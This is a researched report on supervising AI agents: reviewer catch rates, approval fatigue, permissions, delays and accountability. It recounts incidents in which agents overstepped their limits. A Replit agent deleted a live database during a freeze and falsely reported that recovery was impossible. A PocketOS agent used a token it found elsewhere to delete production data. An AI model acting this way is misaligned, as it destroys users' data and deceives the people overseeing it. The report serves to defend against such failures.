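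### People who supervise agents

A doctor who receives a suggestion still makes the diagnosis, whereas someone who supervises an agent usually judges finished work without having followed how it was produced.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic programming skills complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed an automatic check in two others. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results.

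In 65 of the 71 failures, participants did more than the compulsory check. But in 23 cases they did only something generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. In one defect, relevant to any shop with a refund agent, code that was supposed to total members' charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could expose this by entering a charge and an equal refund and checking that the balance was zero. Running the supplied example again might not reveal it. In five cases, participants produced evidence of a defect but misread it.

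The share of defects fixed ranged from 75% for the ignored refunds to 8% for a timetable fault that merged back-to-back classes. The shop's 80% catch rate therefore varies by kind of error, and staff could be missing almost all errors of one kind even though the average is high.

Reviewers' confidence doesn't show which reviews failed. When participants left a defect in place, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five 79% of the time. Participants spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they fixed the defect as on tasks where they didn't, though that time included the repair itself. Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

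*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of an agent that operates a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants affected noticed the estimate, and none of those three reached the right answer.

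In the second study, participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with it and 73% without it, too small a difference to mean much with 12 people. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 without it. A deployer that gives reviewers a clearer interface should check whether they catch more errors, because it may only make them more confident.

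Experienced developers take shortcuts too. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them, who put much of their effort in before the agent started, by setting limits and planning the work with it. When they reviewed the finished code, some treated passed tests as a guarantee that it was correct, a shortcut that would have missed every silent defect in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), how closely software practitioners watched an agent depended on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, how much time they had and how tired they were. Reviewers who don't inspect the record have to rely on the agent's own report, which may be inaccurate, as *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out.

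Supervision still prevents some mistakes. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people were less likely to fall for manipulative web designs in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised an agent. They often stopped the agent as soon as it did something unexpected. But they concentrated on the path the agent had chosen and noticed less of the rest of the page.

### How often users click "approve"

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone does not prove carelessness, because most prompts are probably for safe commands. Even a perfect reviewer of the refund agent would approve 98% of its decisions. Finding out whether reviewers are paying attention requires showing them a request they should refuse.

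Anthropic measured how often 1,053 paid professional testers refused a dangerous command. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and a research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were working in a test environment, so they had less to lose than people protecting their own files and may have been less careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start. Anthropic also published the results to support an automatic check that it was about to make the default. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still approve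 most of them.

Many users have stopped reviewing altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions that control a computer). An organisation that relies on these prompts as a safeguard should find out how many of its staff still see them.

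### Does overseeing an agent make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, an agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than a person can read them, and that person is usually also trying to get their own work done. Overloaded people fall back on rules of thumb and approve by habit. Because the agent does the work, they also get less practice at it and gradually lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes.

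Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident reports that are easy to skim, which will make careless approval more likely.

Some parts of this argument have better evidence than others, and the feedback loop is still a hypothesis. Experiments and interviews with users of agents support the claim that people take shortcuts and approve too readily. The claim that they lose skill rests mainly on research into older automation, medicine and chatbots, including a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. For agents, the evidence of skill loss is mostly users' own reports. One interviewee told Dissanayake and colleagues that "my coding skills are getting rusty". Measuring lasting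 loss would require testing the same reviewers over months. The fall in the testers' catch rate within a session could be due to ordinary tiredness, which a break might cure.

However, people in one experiment got better at overseeing an agent within a single session, after they found out what they had missed. Halfway through, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Participants did not check more often, but they aimed their checks better and interpreted the results more accurately. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, or from suspecting that the tasks contained traps.

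That gives some support to an objection Mitchell and colleagues consider, that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions in the middle of a changing plan. People also need to learn about their mistakes before they can adapt, and a clerk who approves an overpayment will probably never hear about it.

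### Review as cover for a bad system

Ben Green goes further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), arguing that people cannot reliably correct a government algorithm's mistakes, so a rule requiring them to do so provides a false sense of security. The rule makes a flawed system look acceptable and lets the agency avoid responsibility for the harm. In the shop, a manager might similarly justify launching a poor refund agent by saying that a clerk approves every payment, then blame the clerk for the ones that go wrong.

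Mitchell and colleagues want developers and deployers to repair human review, but Green's argument implies that an organisation should first decide whether to use the system at all. That argument is strongest where nobody has measured what reviewers catch, and weaker where they have been shown to catch a lot. A deployer can respond by relying on review only for the share of errors it has been shown to catch. If clerks checked all of the refund agent's decisions and caught 80% of its 200 monthly errors, 40 would remain. At the 39% that Dissanayake and colleagues measured, 122 would remain, and at the 13.6% from Anthropic's test, 173. If 173 wrong refunds a month would be unacceptable, requiring human approval at that last catch rate would not make the agent acceptable.

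### When people improve the result

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (g = −0.23).

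The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the pair outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI did better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one research team. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the pair 69%. When it was to classify pictures of birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

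In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, much as they would at a checkpoint. However, the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023 and mostly concern single decisions, not long jobs by agents. They suggest that giving a clerk the final say is useful to the shop while clerks get 1% of refunds wrong and the agent gets 2% wrong. If the agent's error rate fell to 0.5%, the same checkpoint could start to add errors.

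The studies may also underestimate what reviewers could achieve. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the same research and found that only ten of the 74 published studies told participants the right answers. When people received both the AI's explanations and the right answers, human–AI pairs tended to outperform the better partner working alone (g = 0.30, though the interval includes zero). When they received only explanations, the pairs did worse than the better partner (g = −0.31). These comparisons are between different studies, so feedback may not be the cause, but they agree with the improvement that Dissanayake and colleagues saw. A shop that audits its refunds already has the right answers to give its reviewers.

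### Fewer and weightier questions

The simplest fix is to ask people for approval less often. Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of whole plans. A plan lets them judge whether the agent is about to do what they wanted. Mitchell and colleagues similarly suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the reviewer all the changes together.

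People also reject plans because they have changed their minds or prefer another approach, so the 39% does not measure how often they catch mistakes. Anthropic's figures also do not establish that the same people would catch more dangerous commands if they saw fewer prompts. The drawback of asking less often is that the agent acts alone for longer between reviews, so this approach suits work that the deployer can undo after reviewing the batch.

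### Deciding before seeing the agent's answer

A reviewer who has to record a decision before seeing the agent's cannot simply copy it. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared this order with the reverse in a trial with 70 US doctors. Those who made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's scored 82%, and those who saw the AI's first scored 85%, which is not a significant difference. Doctors without AI scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's answer first did nine percentage points better.

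This is a weak test of the repair, because the researchers didn't plant errors and the AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors who used it. Doctors could therefore do well by following its advice. In the trial, the AI's analysis seemed to lean towards what the doctor had written, even though the researchers had told it to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer. A deployer that wants two independent opinions should use software that stops the human and the AI from seeing each other's answers.

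An independent decision by a clerk also costs the shop more, at $4 compared with $3 for a review and 50 cents for the agent's decision. The method therefore makes more sense for large refunds and a small random sample than for the whole queue.

### Planted errors and rotation

Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in an agent's output to find out whether reviewers catch them. The shop could add 50 wrong decisions to the clerks' queue each month, at a cost of $150 in review time, and block payment on any that the clerks approved. If the clerks caught 40, their catch rate for such errors would probably be between 67% and 89%. The shop could then use this estimate in the cost rule instead of a guess.

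The estimate covers only the kinds of error the shop thinks to plant. Planted errors that are too obvious will make reviewers look better than they are, so the shop should copy real mistakes from its audits. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that planting errors is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to rate individual staff. Reviewers who know the score matters may learn to recognise the planted errors instead of checking the work.

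Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The finding is tentative because the second group had only six people. If it holds, a monthly reminder would do very little, and reviewers would need to see errors often. Sending them the riskiest requests is one way to do this. In the earlier shop example, 150 of the 1,000 riskiest requests contained an error, so about one in seven requests a clerk reviewed would contain one.

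Rotation is the remedy with the least direct evidence. The low catch rate after 50 prompts is a reason for shorter sessions, but none of the experiments with agents tested breaks or changes of task. Mitchell and colleagues propose moving people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same work so that they get a rest and keep their skills. If the shop's clerks spent one day a week deciding refunds without the agent, the shop would also get an up-to-date human error rate to compare with the agent's.

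### Help from another AI

A second AI can direct a reviewer's attention. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. All the physicians could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. The rating was based on the average judgement of three models from other families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't separate their effects, and a traffic light will mislead reviewers wherever the models make the same mistake.

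Software can also do the checking. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, however long the session had lasted. It stopped 800 commands that the testers had approved. The testers stopped six that it had allowed, so using both would have blocked 943. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own setting, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

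### Which errors a checkpoint can catch

A human checkpoint protects most when the reviewer knows something the agent doesn't. In the aquarium task, the agent usually assumed the family came from outside Washington state, whose residents pay less. No automatic test could have found that mistake, but the family could have corrected it in a second if the agent had stated its assumption. The shop's clerks have the same advantage when a customer's circumstances fall outside the written returns policy, or when a manager has promised something that isn't in the records.

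Checkpoints also work for errors that reviewers can spot by comparing the agent's output with independent evidence. A clerk who sees the original order next to the proposed refund can notice that the customer never bought the item, but a clerk who sees only the agent's summary has to trust it. People defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. So if a check means searching through records for ten minutes, the shop should expect clerks to skip it.

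A checkpoint adds much less protection against omissions in work that looks complete, such as an earlier partial refund that the agent overlooked and left out of its summary. It is also weak against a rare dangerous action in a long run of harmless ones, and it can do harm where the agent is better at the task than the reviewer. Software can handle some of these cases without human review. A payment system that adds up all earlier refunds and rejects any that would take the total above the order price will stop the 500th overpayment as reliably as the first.

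## Which permissions limit the damage when an agent is wrong?

The most useful permissions limit an agent to what its task needs and give the deployer time to undo what it does, though they don't make the agent more accurate.

A permission limits what an agent can do even when the agent fails to follow its instructions. An instruction such as "do not touch production data" (data in the live system that customers use) is text that the model reads along with everything else in the job. Models usually follow such instructions, as Pochampally's tests of written policies found. But if the refund agent broke a rule only once in 10,000 requests, that would still happen about once a month. A model can also misjudge whether a rule applies, for example by treating a live database as a test copy.

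### The Replit case

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, a company whose users describe the software they want in ordinary language. Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who start software businesses. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's live database, which SaaStr says held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

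Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing, and had given eleven warnings in capital letters. SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". Fortune (2025) describes the freeze as a measure to prevent changes to live systems, but it was only an instruction, because Replit's platform gave users no way to enforce a freeze. Lemkin also hadn't realised that test and live data shared a single database. When some queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands on that database.

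The agent then falsely reported that recovery was impossible because it had "destroyed all database versions", but Lemkin recovered the data himself. He also accused the agent of inventing reports and user data to cover up the loss. According to TechTarget, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents. That may explain the false report, since the agent had no reliable information about backups. Its later statement that it had "panicked" is weak evidence of the cause, because a model will produce a plausible explanation for a mistake whether or not the explanation is true.

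Masad announced changes within 72 hours. Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones and restrict the agent to test databases by default. It would also improve its restore function, give the agent the missing documents and add a planning mode in which users could discuss work without risking changes. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that the separation was still in beta testing and that Replit would compensate Lemkin. Separate databases would have limited the deletion to test data. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

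### Similar accidents at other companies

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the live system used for testing. It ran into a problem with its login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It did this with a token (a kind of password for software) that it had found in an unrelated file.

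The agent's written rules banned guessing. They also banned destructive commands in Git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user requested them. The model had to work out that the second rule's purpose extended to storage volumes. A permission to delete doesn't depend on the model's interpretation, since the hosting system either accepts the command or rejects it.

Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could delete anything. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the hosting company Railway's version of events. The token could reach everything in the customer's account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but its set-up process didn't make that option obvious. A token that could only manage web addresses would have contained the accident. Railway's narrower tokens might not have, because they limit access by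 project or environment, and managing a live site's address could still require a token for the live project.

A delay would also have limited the damage. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that interface. It also recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

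Amazon disputes how much its agent, Kiro, contributed to an outage in December 2025. According to the *Financial Times*, as relayed by The Decoder, engineers let Kiro make changes to a system and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a service for 13 hours. Amazon blames an employee's misconfigured access and says the outage affected one tool, for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026) reports that Kiro normally needs approval from two people, but it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected.

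An Amazon spokesperson told The Stack that this was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". For a deployer, the two are hard to separate, because access determines how much damage an agent's bad choice can do. If Kiro had run under its own role, without permission to delete a live environment, the engineer's excess access would not have mattered. Amazon now requires a colleague's review before anyone gets access to production.

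Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. Amazon says only one involved an AI tool. An engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. The tool hadn't changed anything itself, so tighter limits on its access would not have helped. Applying the engineer's change to a small part of the site first might have contained the mistake, but Amazon doesn't describe the change in enough detail to be sure.

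Much of the evidence about these accidents comes from companies with an interest in the outcome, and Crane wrote before Railway had recovered the data. But Crane and Railway agree on the main point, that the agent had more access than its job required. Amazon and its critics agree on the same point about Kiro.

### Limiting what an agent can reach

Least privilege is the security rule that an agent gets only the access its task needs. Limiting the refund agent to the order it is handling removes the leak that would have cost the shop an average of $200,000 a month. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that software should check each tool call when the agent makes it. A valid password proves which agent is calling, but the system must also check whether that agent may take this action, for this task, on this person's behalf.

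Limiting an agent's permissions mostly takes staff time. Someone has to work out what each task needs, and if they forget something, the agent stops until they add it. People grant broad access to avoid this work. Before launch, a deployer should use the agent's credentials to attempt several forbidden actions on disposable data. This test could have exposed both the excess access at Amazon and the unexpected powers of Crane's token.

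Read-only access lets an agent consult data without changing it, so it would have protected Lemkin's database during the freeze. It doesn't stop an agent from leaking what it reads or giving bad advice, as the incident on Amazon's shopping site illustrates. It also means someone else has to make every change. If clerks had to enter the refund agent's 10,000 decisions by hand at one minute each, they would need about 167 hours a month. Read-only access is therefore better suited to agents that write reports or diagnose faults than to agents whose job is to act.

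If the test and live systems are separate, an agent can make changes freely in the test system while customers use the live one. The deployer has to pay for the second system and keep it similar to the first. Test data may also lack the unusual cases that cause trouble in live work, so other limits are still needed after a successful test.

A test environment protects live data only if the agent cannot change that data from inside it. The PocketOS agent began in a staging environment but found a token for the live one. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a developer asked Claude Code to rebuild a test copy of some files and leave the originals alone. The copy contained 614 folders that were pointers to the originals. When the agent cleaned up, it followed the pointers and deleted about 48,000 working files in under two minutes, along with the saved history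 the developer needed to restore them. This account comes from one developer's Reddit post, since removed, so it is weaker evidence than the others. Read-only access to the originals would have stopped the deletion even though the test copy was faulty.

### Delays and backups

Abdelwahab describes Railway's approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Railway collects a user's edits in a list of staged changes, which take effect only after the user reviews and deploys them. A delay after the decision helps when the first review misses something.

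How much a delay helps depends on how quickly people notice mistakes. Suppose the shop holds each refund for 48 hours and is equally likely to find an undiscovered error in any hour. If it takes one day on average to find an error, the shop can cancel about 86% of mistaken refunds before the money leaves. If it takes ten days, the shop can cancel only about 18%. Either way, every customer waits two days longer. A delay also works badly for some deletions, such as erasing personal data at a customer's request.

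Backups protect against mistakes that get through, provided the agent can't delete them too. Crane quotes Railway's documentation as warning that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Railway kept separate backups for disasters at its data centres, but Crane didn't know whether Railway could recover anything. He restored a three-month-old copy while he waited. A deployer should keep backups in an account that the agent has no credentials for.

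A backup can't restore work done after the last copy. If the shop backs up its refund records once a day and then loses them, it will lose 12 hours of work on average, or about 167 decisions. More frequent copies reduce the loss but take more storage. Staff also need to practise restoring records from the copies, partly so that they never have to rely on the agent to tell them whether recovery is possible.

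### Spending limits and expiring credentials

A limit on each payment does not limit the total. If the refund agent may pay up to $100 at a time, a fault that makes it issue 1,000 refunds of $99 will cost $99,000 without breaking the rule. Surapani and colleagues identify limits on cumulative effects as one of the main unsolved problems in controlling agents' access. Such limits are harder to set when the effects are spread over several systems or are hard to count. For a single payment system, the shop can set a daily cap.

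Suppose the shop refunds $10,000 on an ordinary day and $15,000 on a busy one. With a daily cap of $16,000, the agent could not pay out more than that in a day, whatever the fault. But the cap would also block valid refunds after Christmas, so a person needs the authority to raise it.

Rate limits restrict how often an agent can act. If the developer's computer had allowed 100 deletions a minute, the September clean-up would have taken over nine hours, leaving plenty of time to stop it. The roughly 7,300 deletions the developer wanted would have taken about 73 minutes. A rate limit would not have helped at PocketOS, because a single command deleted the whole volume.

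Expiry dates on credentials limit how long a forgotten token can be misused. Crane's token was long-lived, so it still worked when the agent came across it. Railway's newer connection for AI tools issues short-lived tokens and keeps none on the user's disk. But a job that outlasts its credentials will fail partway through unless the software renews them. Expiry also doesn't prevent damage while a token is valid, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

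### Separating the agent that proposes from the software that pays

A deployer can let an agent propose an action but give only another program the credentials to carry it out. The refund agent might submit an order number, an amount and a reason. The payment program would then look up the order itself, subtract any earlier refunds from what the customer paid, and reject a request for more than the remainder. It would send the money only to the original card.

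This arrangement stops duplicate payments and impossible amounts. It can't verify that a customer's photo shows a broken lamp, so a plausible but unjustified refund would still go through. Someone also has to write the rules and update them whenever the returns policy changes. The second program should be ordinary software where possible, since a second language model may make the same mistakes as the first. If it has to be a model, it should receive the original order as well as the first agent's summary.

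For the most destructive actions, the second party can be a person. Crane wants a confirmation that an agent can't complete, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the action through another channel. An agent can type a name, so the first option would not meet that requirement. Approval through a message to the owner's phone would meet it, as long as the agent can't access the phone's messages.

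### Reversibility is a matter of degree

An action is reversible if the deployer can undo its effects in time and without unacceptable losses. Some email systems hold a message for a few seconds after the sender presses "send", during which the sender can cancel it. Once the message arrives, the sender can only send a correction, and the recipient may already have acted on the original.

A paid invoice can take weeks to reverse, and the money comes back only if the supplier or bank cooperates. The law may not help much either. In *Can You Get Your Money Back*, Bramwell (2026) calls the legal protections for people whose agents make a mistaken purchase "murky". A leaked record is even harder to undo, because the shop can't recall copies that other people have made, although it can take the file offline and ask customers to change their passwords.

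Losing data can cause harm even if all of it is later recovered. PocketOS lost its database on a Friday. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct the bookings from payments, calendars and emails. Railway did not announce the recovery until Monday.

The refund agent's actions therefore need different permissions. The $190 limit comes from the earlier cost rule.

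| Action | How far the shop can undo it | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Read the order in the request | Nothing to undo unless the agent passes the data on | Read-only, for that order, until the case closes |
| Search all customer records | A leak is permanent | No access |
| Draft a reply | Completely | No limit |
| Send a reply | Completely for ten minutes, then only by correction | Ten-minute hold, and only to the address on the order |
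| Refuse a refund | Mostly, if the customer appeals | Allowed, with a route to a clerk in every refusal |
| Refund up to $190 | Completely during the hold, then only with the customer's help | 24-hour hold, original card only, within the order price and daily cap |
| Refund more than $190 | As above, with more to lose | Proposal only, and a clerk approves payment |
| Change a customer's address | Easily, but a parcel may already have gone to the wrong place | No access |
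| Delete a record | Completely for 48 hours, then from backup | May mark for deletion, with a 48-hour delay |
| Change its own limits | Not until someone notices | No access |

The route to a clerk helps only customers who challenge a refusal, so the shop should also check a sample of refusals.

### When one agent's error passes to another

Many deployers now have one agent plan a job and hand parts of it to other agents, which use the tools. Surapani and colleagues describe the result as a chain of authority running from the user and the deployer, through the agents, to the tools. Access should never grow at any handover.

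The potential damage grows when an agent with wide access acts for one with narrow access. Suppose a shop's refund agent can open only the current order but can ask a reporting agent, which reads the whole database, for "similar cases". If the reporting agent replies with other customers' names and addresses, the refund agent's limit hasn't protected their data. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The shop can avoid it by attaching the original customer's identity to every request and having the database check that identity, whichever agent is asking. This takes work at every step. Surapani and colleagues found few documented deployments that could reliably trace each action to a person, keep it within what that person had delegated and let them contest it afterwards.

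False output passes along the same chain. Suppose one agent reads the customer's email, a second confirms that the item came back and a third decides the refund. Suppose also that each is wrong 2% of the time, that their errors are independent and that any error spoils the result. The chain will then get 5.9% of requests wrong, or 588 a month, compared with 200 for a single agent. The third agent may reason correctly and still approve a wrong refund because the second falsely reported that the item had arrived.

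Better permissions on the third agent would not correct that statement, but the payment program can prevent a loss by checking the warehouse's own scan of the returned parcel before it pays. Agents should generally pass on the record they relied on, such as a scan number, with their conclusion. The record's date matters too, because an old document can start the same kind of chain, as the wiki did at Amazon.

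Whether the deployer can make these repairs depends on who runs the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems shared between organisations under agreed rules, and the open internet, where no single authority governs the agents. The shop can change the permissions of all its own agents. It can't change how a courier's agent works, but when that agent reports that a parcel has arrived, the shop can decide what proof to require before paying.

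### Do tight permissions remove the benefit?

If a deployer allows an agent only the steps it can foresee, it may get a slower version of ordinary automation. Staff who keep running into blocked actions also have a reason to grant the agent broad access. And a blocked agent may try another route, as the PocketOS agent did when its login details failed.

Limiting what an agent can affect can answer much of this objection. In a test environment with no route to live data, an agent can delete a database, rebuild it and try again without asking anyone. Lemkin's agent could have had more freedom after Replit separated the test and live databases than it had during the freeze, when he wanted to see every change first. The deployer controls what leaves the test environment and doesn't need to approve each step inside it.

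Containment can also reduce the number of questions an agent needs to ask. Under the earlier cost rule, if reviewers catch 80% of errors, the refund agent should ask about a possible $40 loss when its chance of error exceeds 9.4%. Suppose holding refunds lets the shop cancel half of the wrong ones at a cost of $5 each. The average loss per error falls to $22.50, which raises the threshold to about 17%. The agent can then decide more requests alone, leaving the clerks more time for the rest.

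Restricting permissions works less well when an agent's job requires the action that can cause harm. A refund agent has to pay customers, and the payment system can't distinguish a wrong $40 refund from a correct one if both fit the rules. Permissions can cap a day's losses and block access to the customer database, but many of the agent's 200 ordinary mistakes a month would still pass every check.

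## What separates latitude from unmonitored control?

An agent that acts without asking first is still under control if someone can see what it does, stop it in time and withdraw its access, and is accountable for the results. If any of these is missing, the organisation has given the agent unmonitored control, even if nobody meant to. The difference matters most for mistakes that the agent's permissions don't prevent, because the organisation can limit those only by noticing them and acting.

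### The four conditions

Suppose the shop gives the refund agent latitude to pay up to $190 without asking. The shop could meet all four conditions or none of them.

| Condition | How the shop could meet it | How the shop could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can see what the agent does | The payment system logs every refund and alerts a clerk when the pattern changes | The agent writes its own daily summary, which nobody reads |
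| Someone can stop it in time | The clerk on duty can pause all refunds, and payments wait 24 hours | Only a contractor can stop the agent, and payments leave at once |
| Someone can withdraw its access | The agent has its own credentials, which the shop can cancel | The agent shares a password with the accounts department |
| Someone answers for it | A named manager corrects wrong decisions and can switch the agent off | Two departments each think the other is in charge |

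The table does not include prior approval. A shop could require a clerk to approve every refund and still fail if the clerk has stopped reading the requests and nobody knows which credentials the agent uses.

Stopping an agent ends its current run but doesn't withdraw its access, so a restarted agent or another copy can carry on with the same credentials until someone cancels them. The shop also needs another way to do the work. A clerk costs $30 an hour, or $4 a request, which works out to eight minutes per decision. Requests arrive at about 14 an hour around the clock, so replacing the agent would take nearly two clerks on every shift. A shop that has let its clerks go may not be able to manage without the agent for even a day, although it can cancel the credentials in a minute.

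The person responsible for the agent also needs authority over it. A manager who takes the blame for wrong refunds but has to ask another department to pause refunds will usually act too late.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Experienced users rely less on prior approval. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, examined Claude Code sessions and about a million tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build agents. The share of Claude Code sessions in which every action was approved automatically was about 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions and more than 40% among people with 750.

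Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts work until it stops. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers check each action beforehand and so rarely need to step in, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but the interruption rate is a rough measure of supervision. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to go on alone. If those shares hold for experienced users, they supply such context or corrections in about 3% of turns, but we can't tell from the study how many turns needed correcting.

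The comparison is also between different people. It covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had run about five a day and was probably not typical. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so some newcomers may not have changed the setting yet.

Claude often stopped without being interrupted. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. These questions help a user who hasn't decided what they want, but they don't protect the user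 when the agent is confident and wrong.

On the public API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, or about 8,000 calls in the sample. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, partly because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps.

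The 73% figure is probably too high, because Claude classified the calls and Anthropic's staff, checking some by hand, found that it sometimes reported a person's involvement where there was none. The company could not see whether a customer's employees reviewed the work later, or whether an action was real or part of a test. Because Anthropic sampled individual calls, jobs with many steps count more heavily than short ones.

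All the data come from one provider, and nearly half the API calls were for software engineering, where people can test the output before releasing it. Checking an agent's legal or medical work may take as much expertise as doing it, so the shift from approving to monitoring could be slower or riskier in those fields.

### Does latitude lag behind capability?

Anthropic concludes that the latitude people give its models "lags behind what they can handle". Its main evidence is running time, which for the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out, which suggests that existing models could already work for longer than people let them. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell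 from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

Anthropic also mentions METR's 50% time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but warns that it is not directly comparable to the length of Claude Code's turns. The two figures may not show a gap at all, because the horizon measures how long a task takes a human expert. An agent working seven times as fast would finish a five-hour task in 43 minutes, about as long as Claude Code's longest turns.

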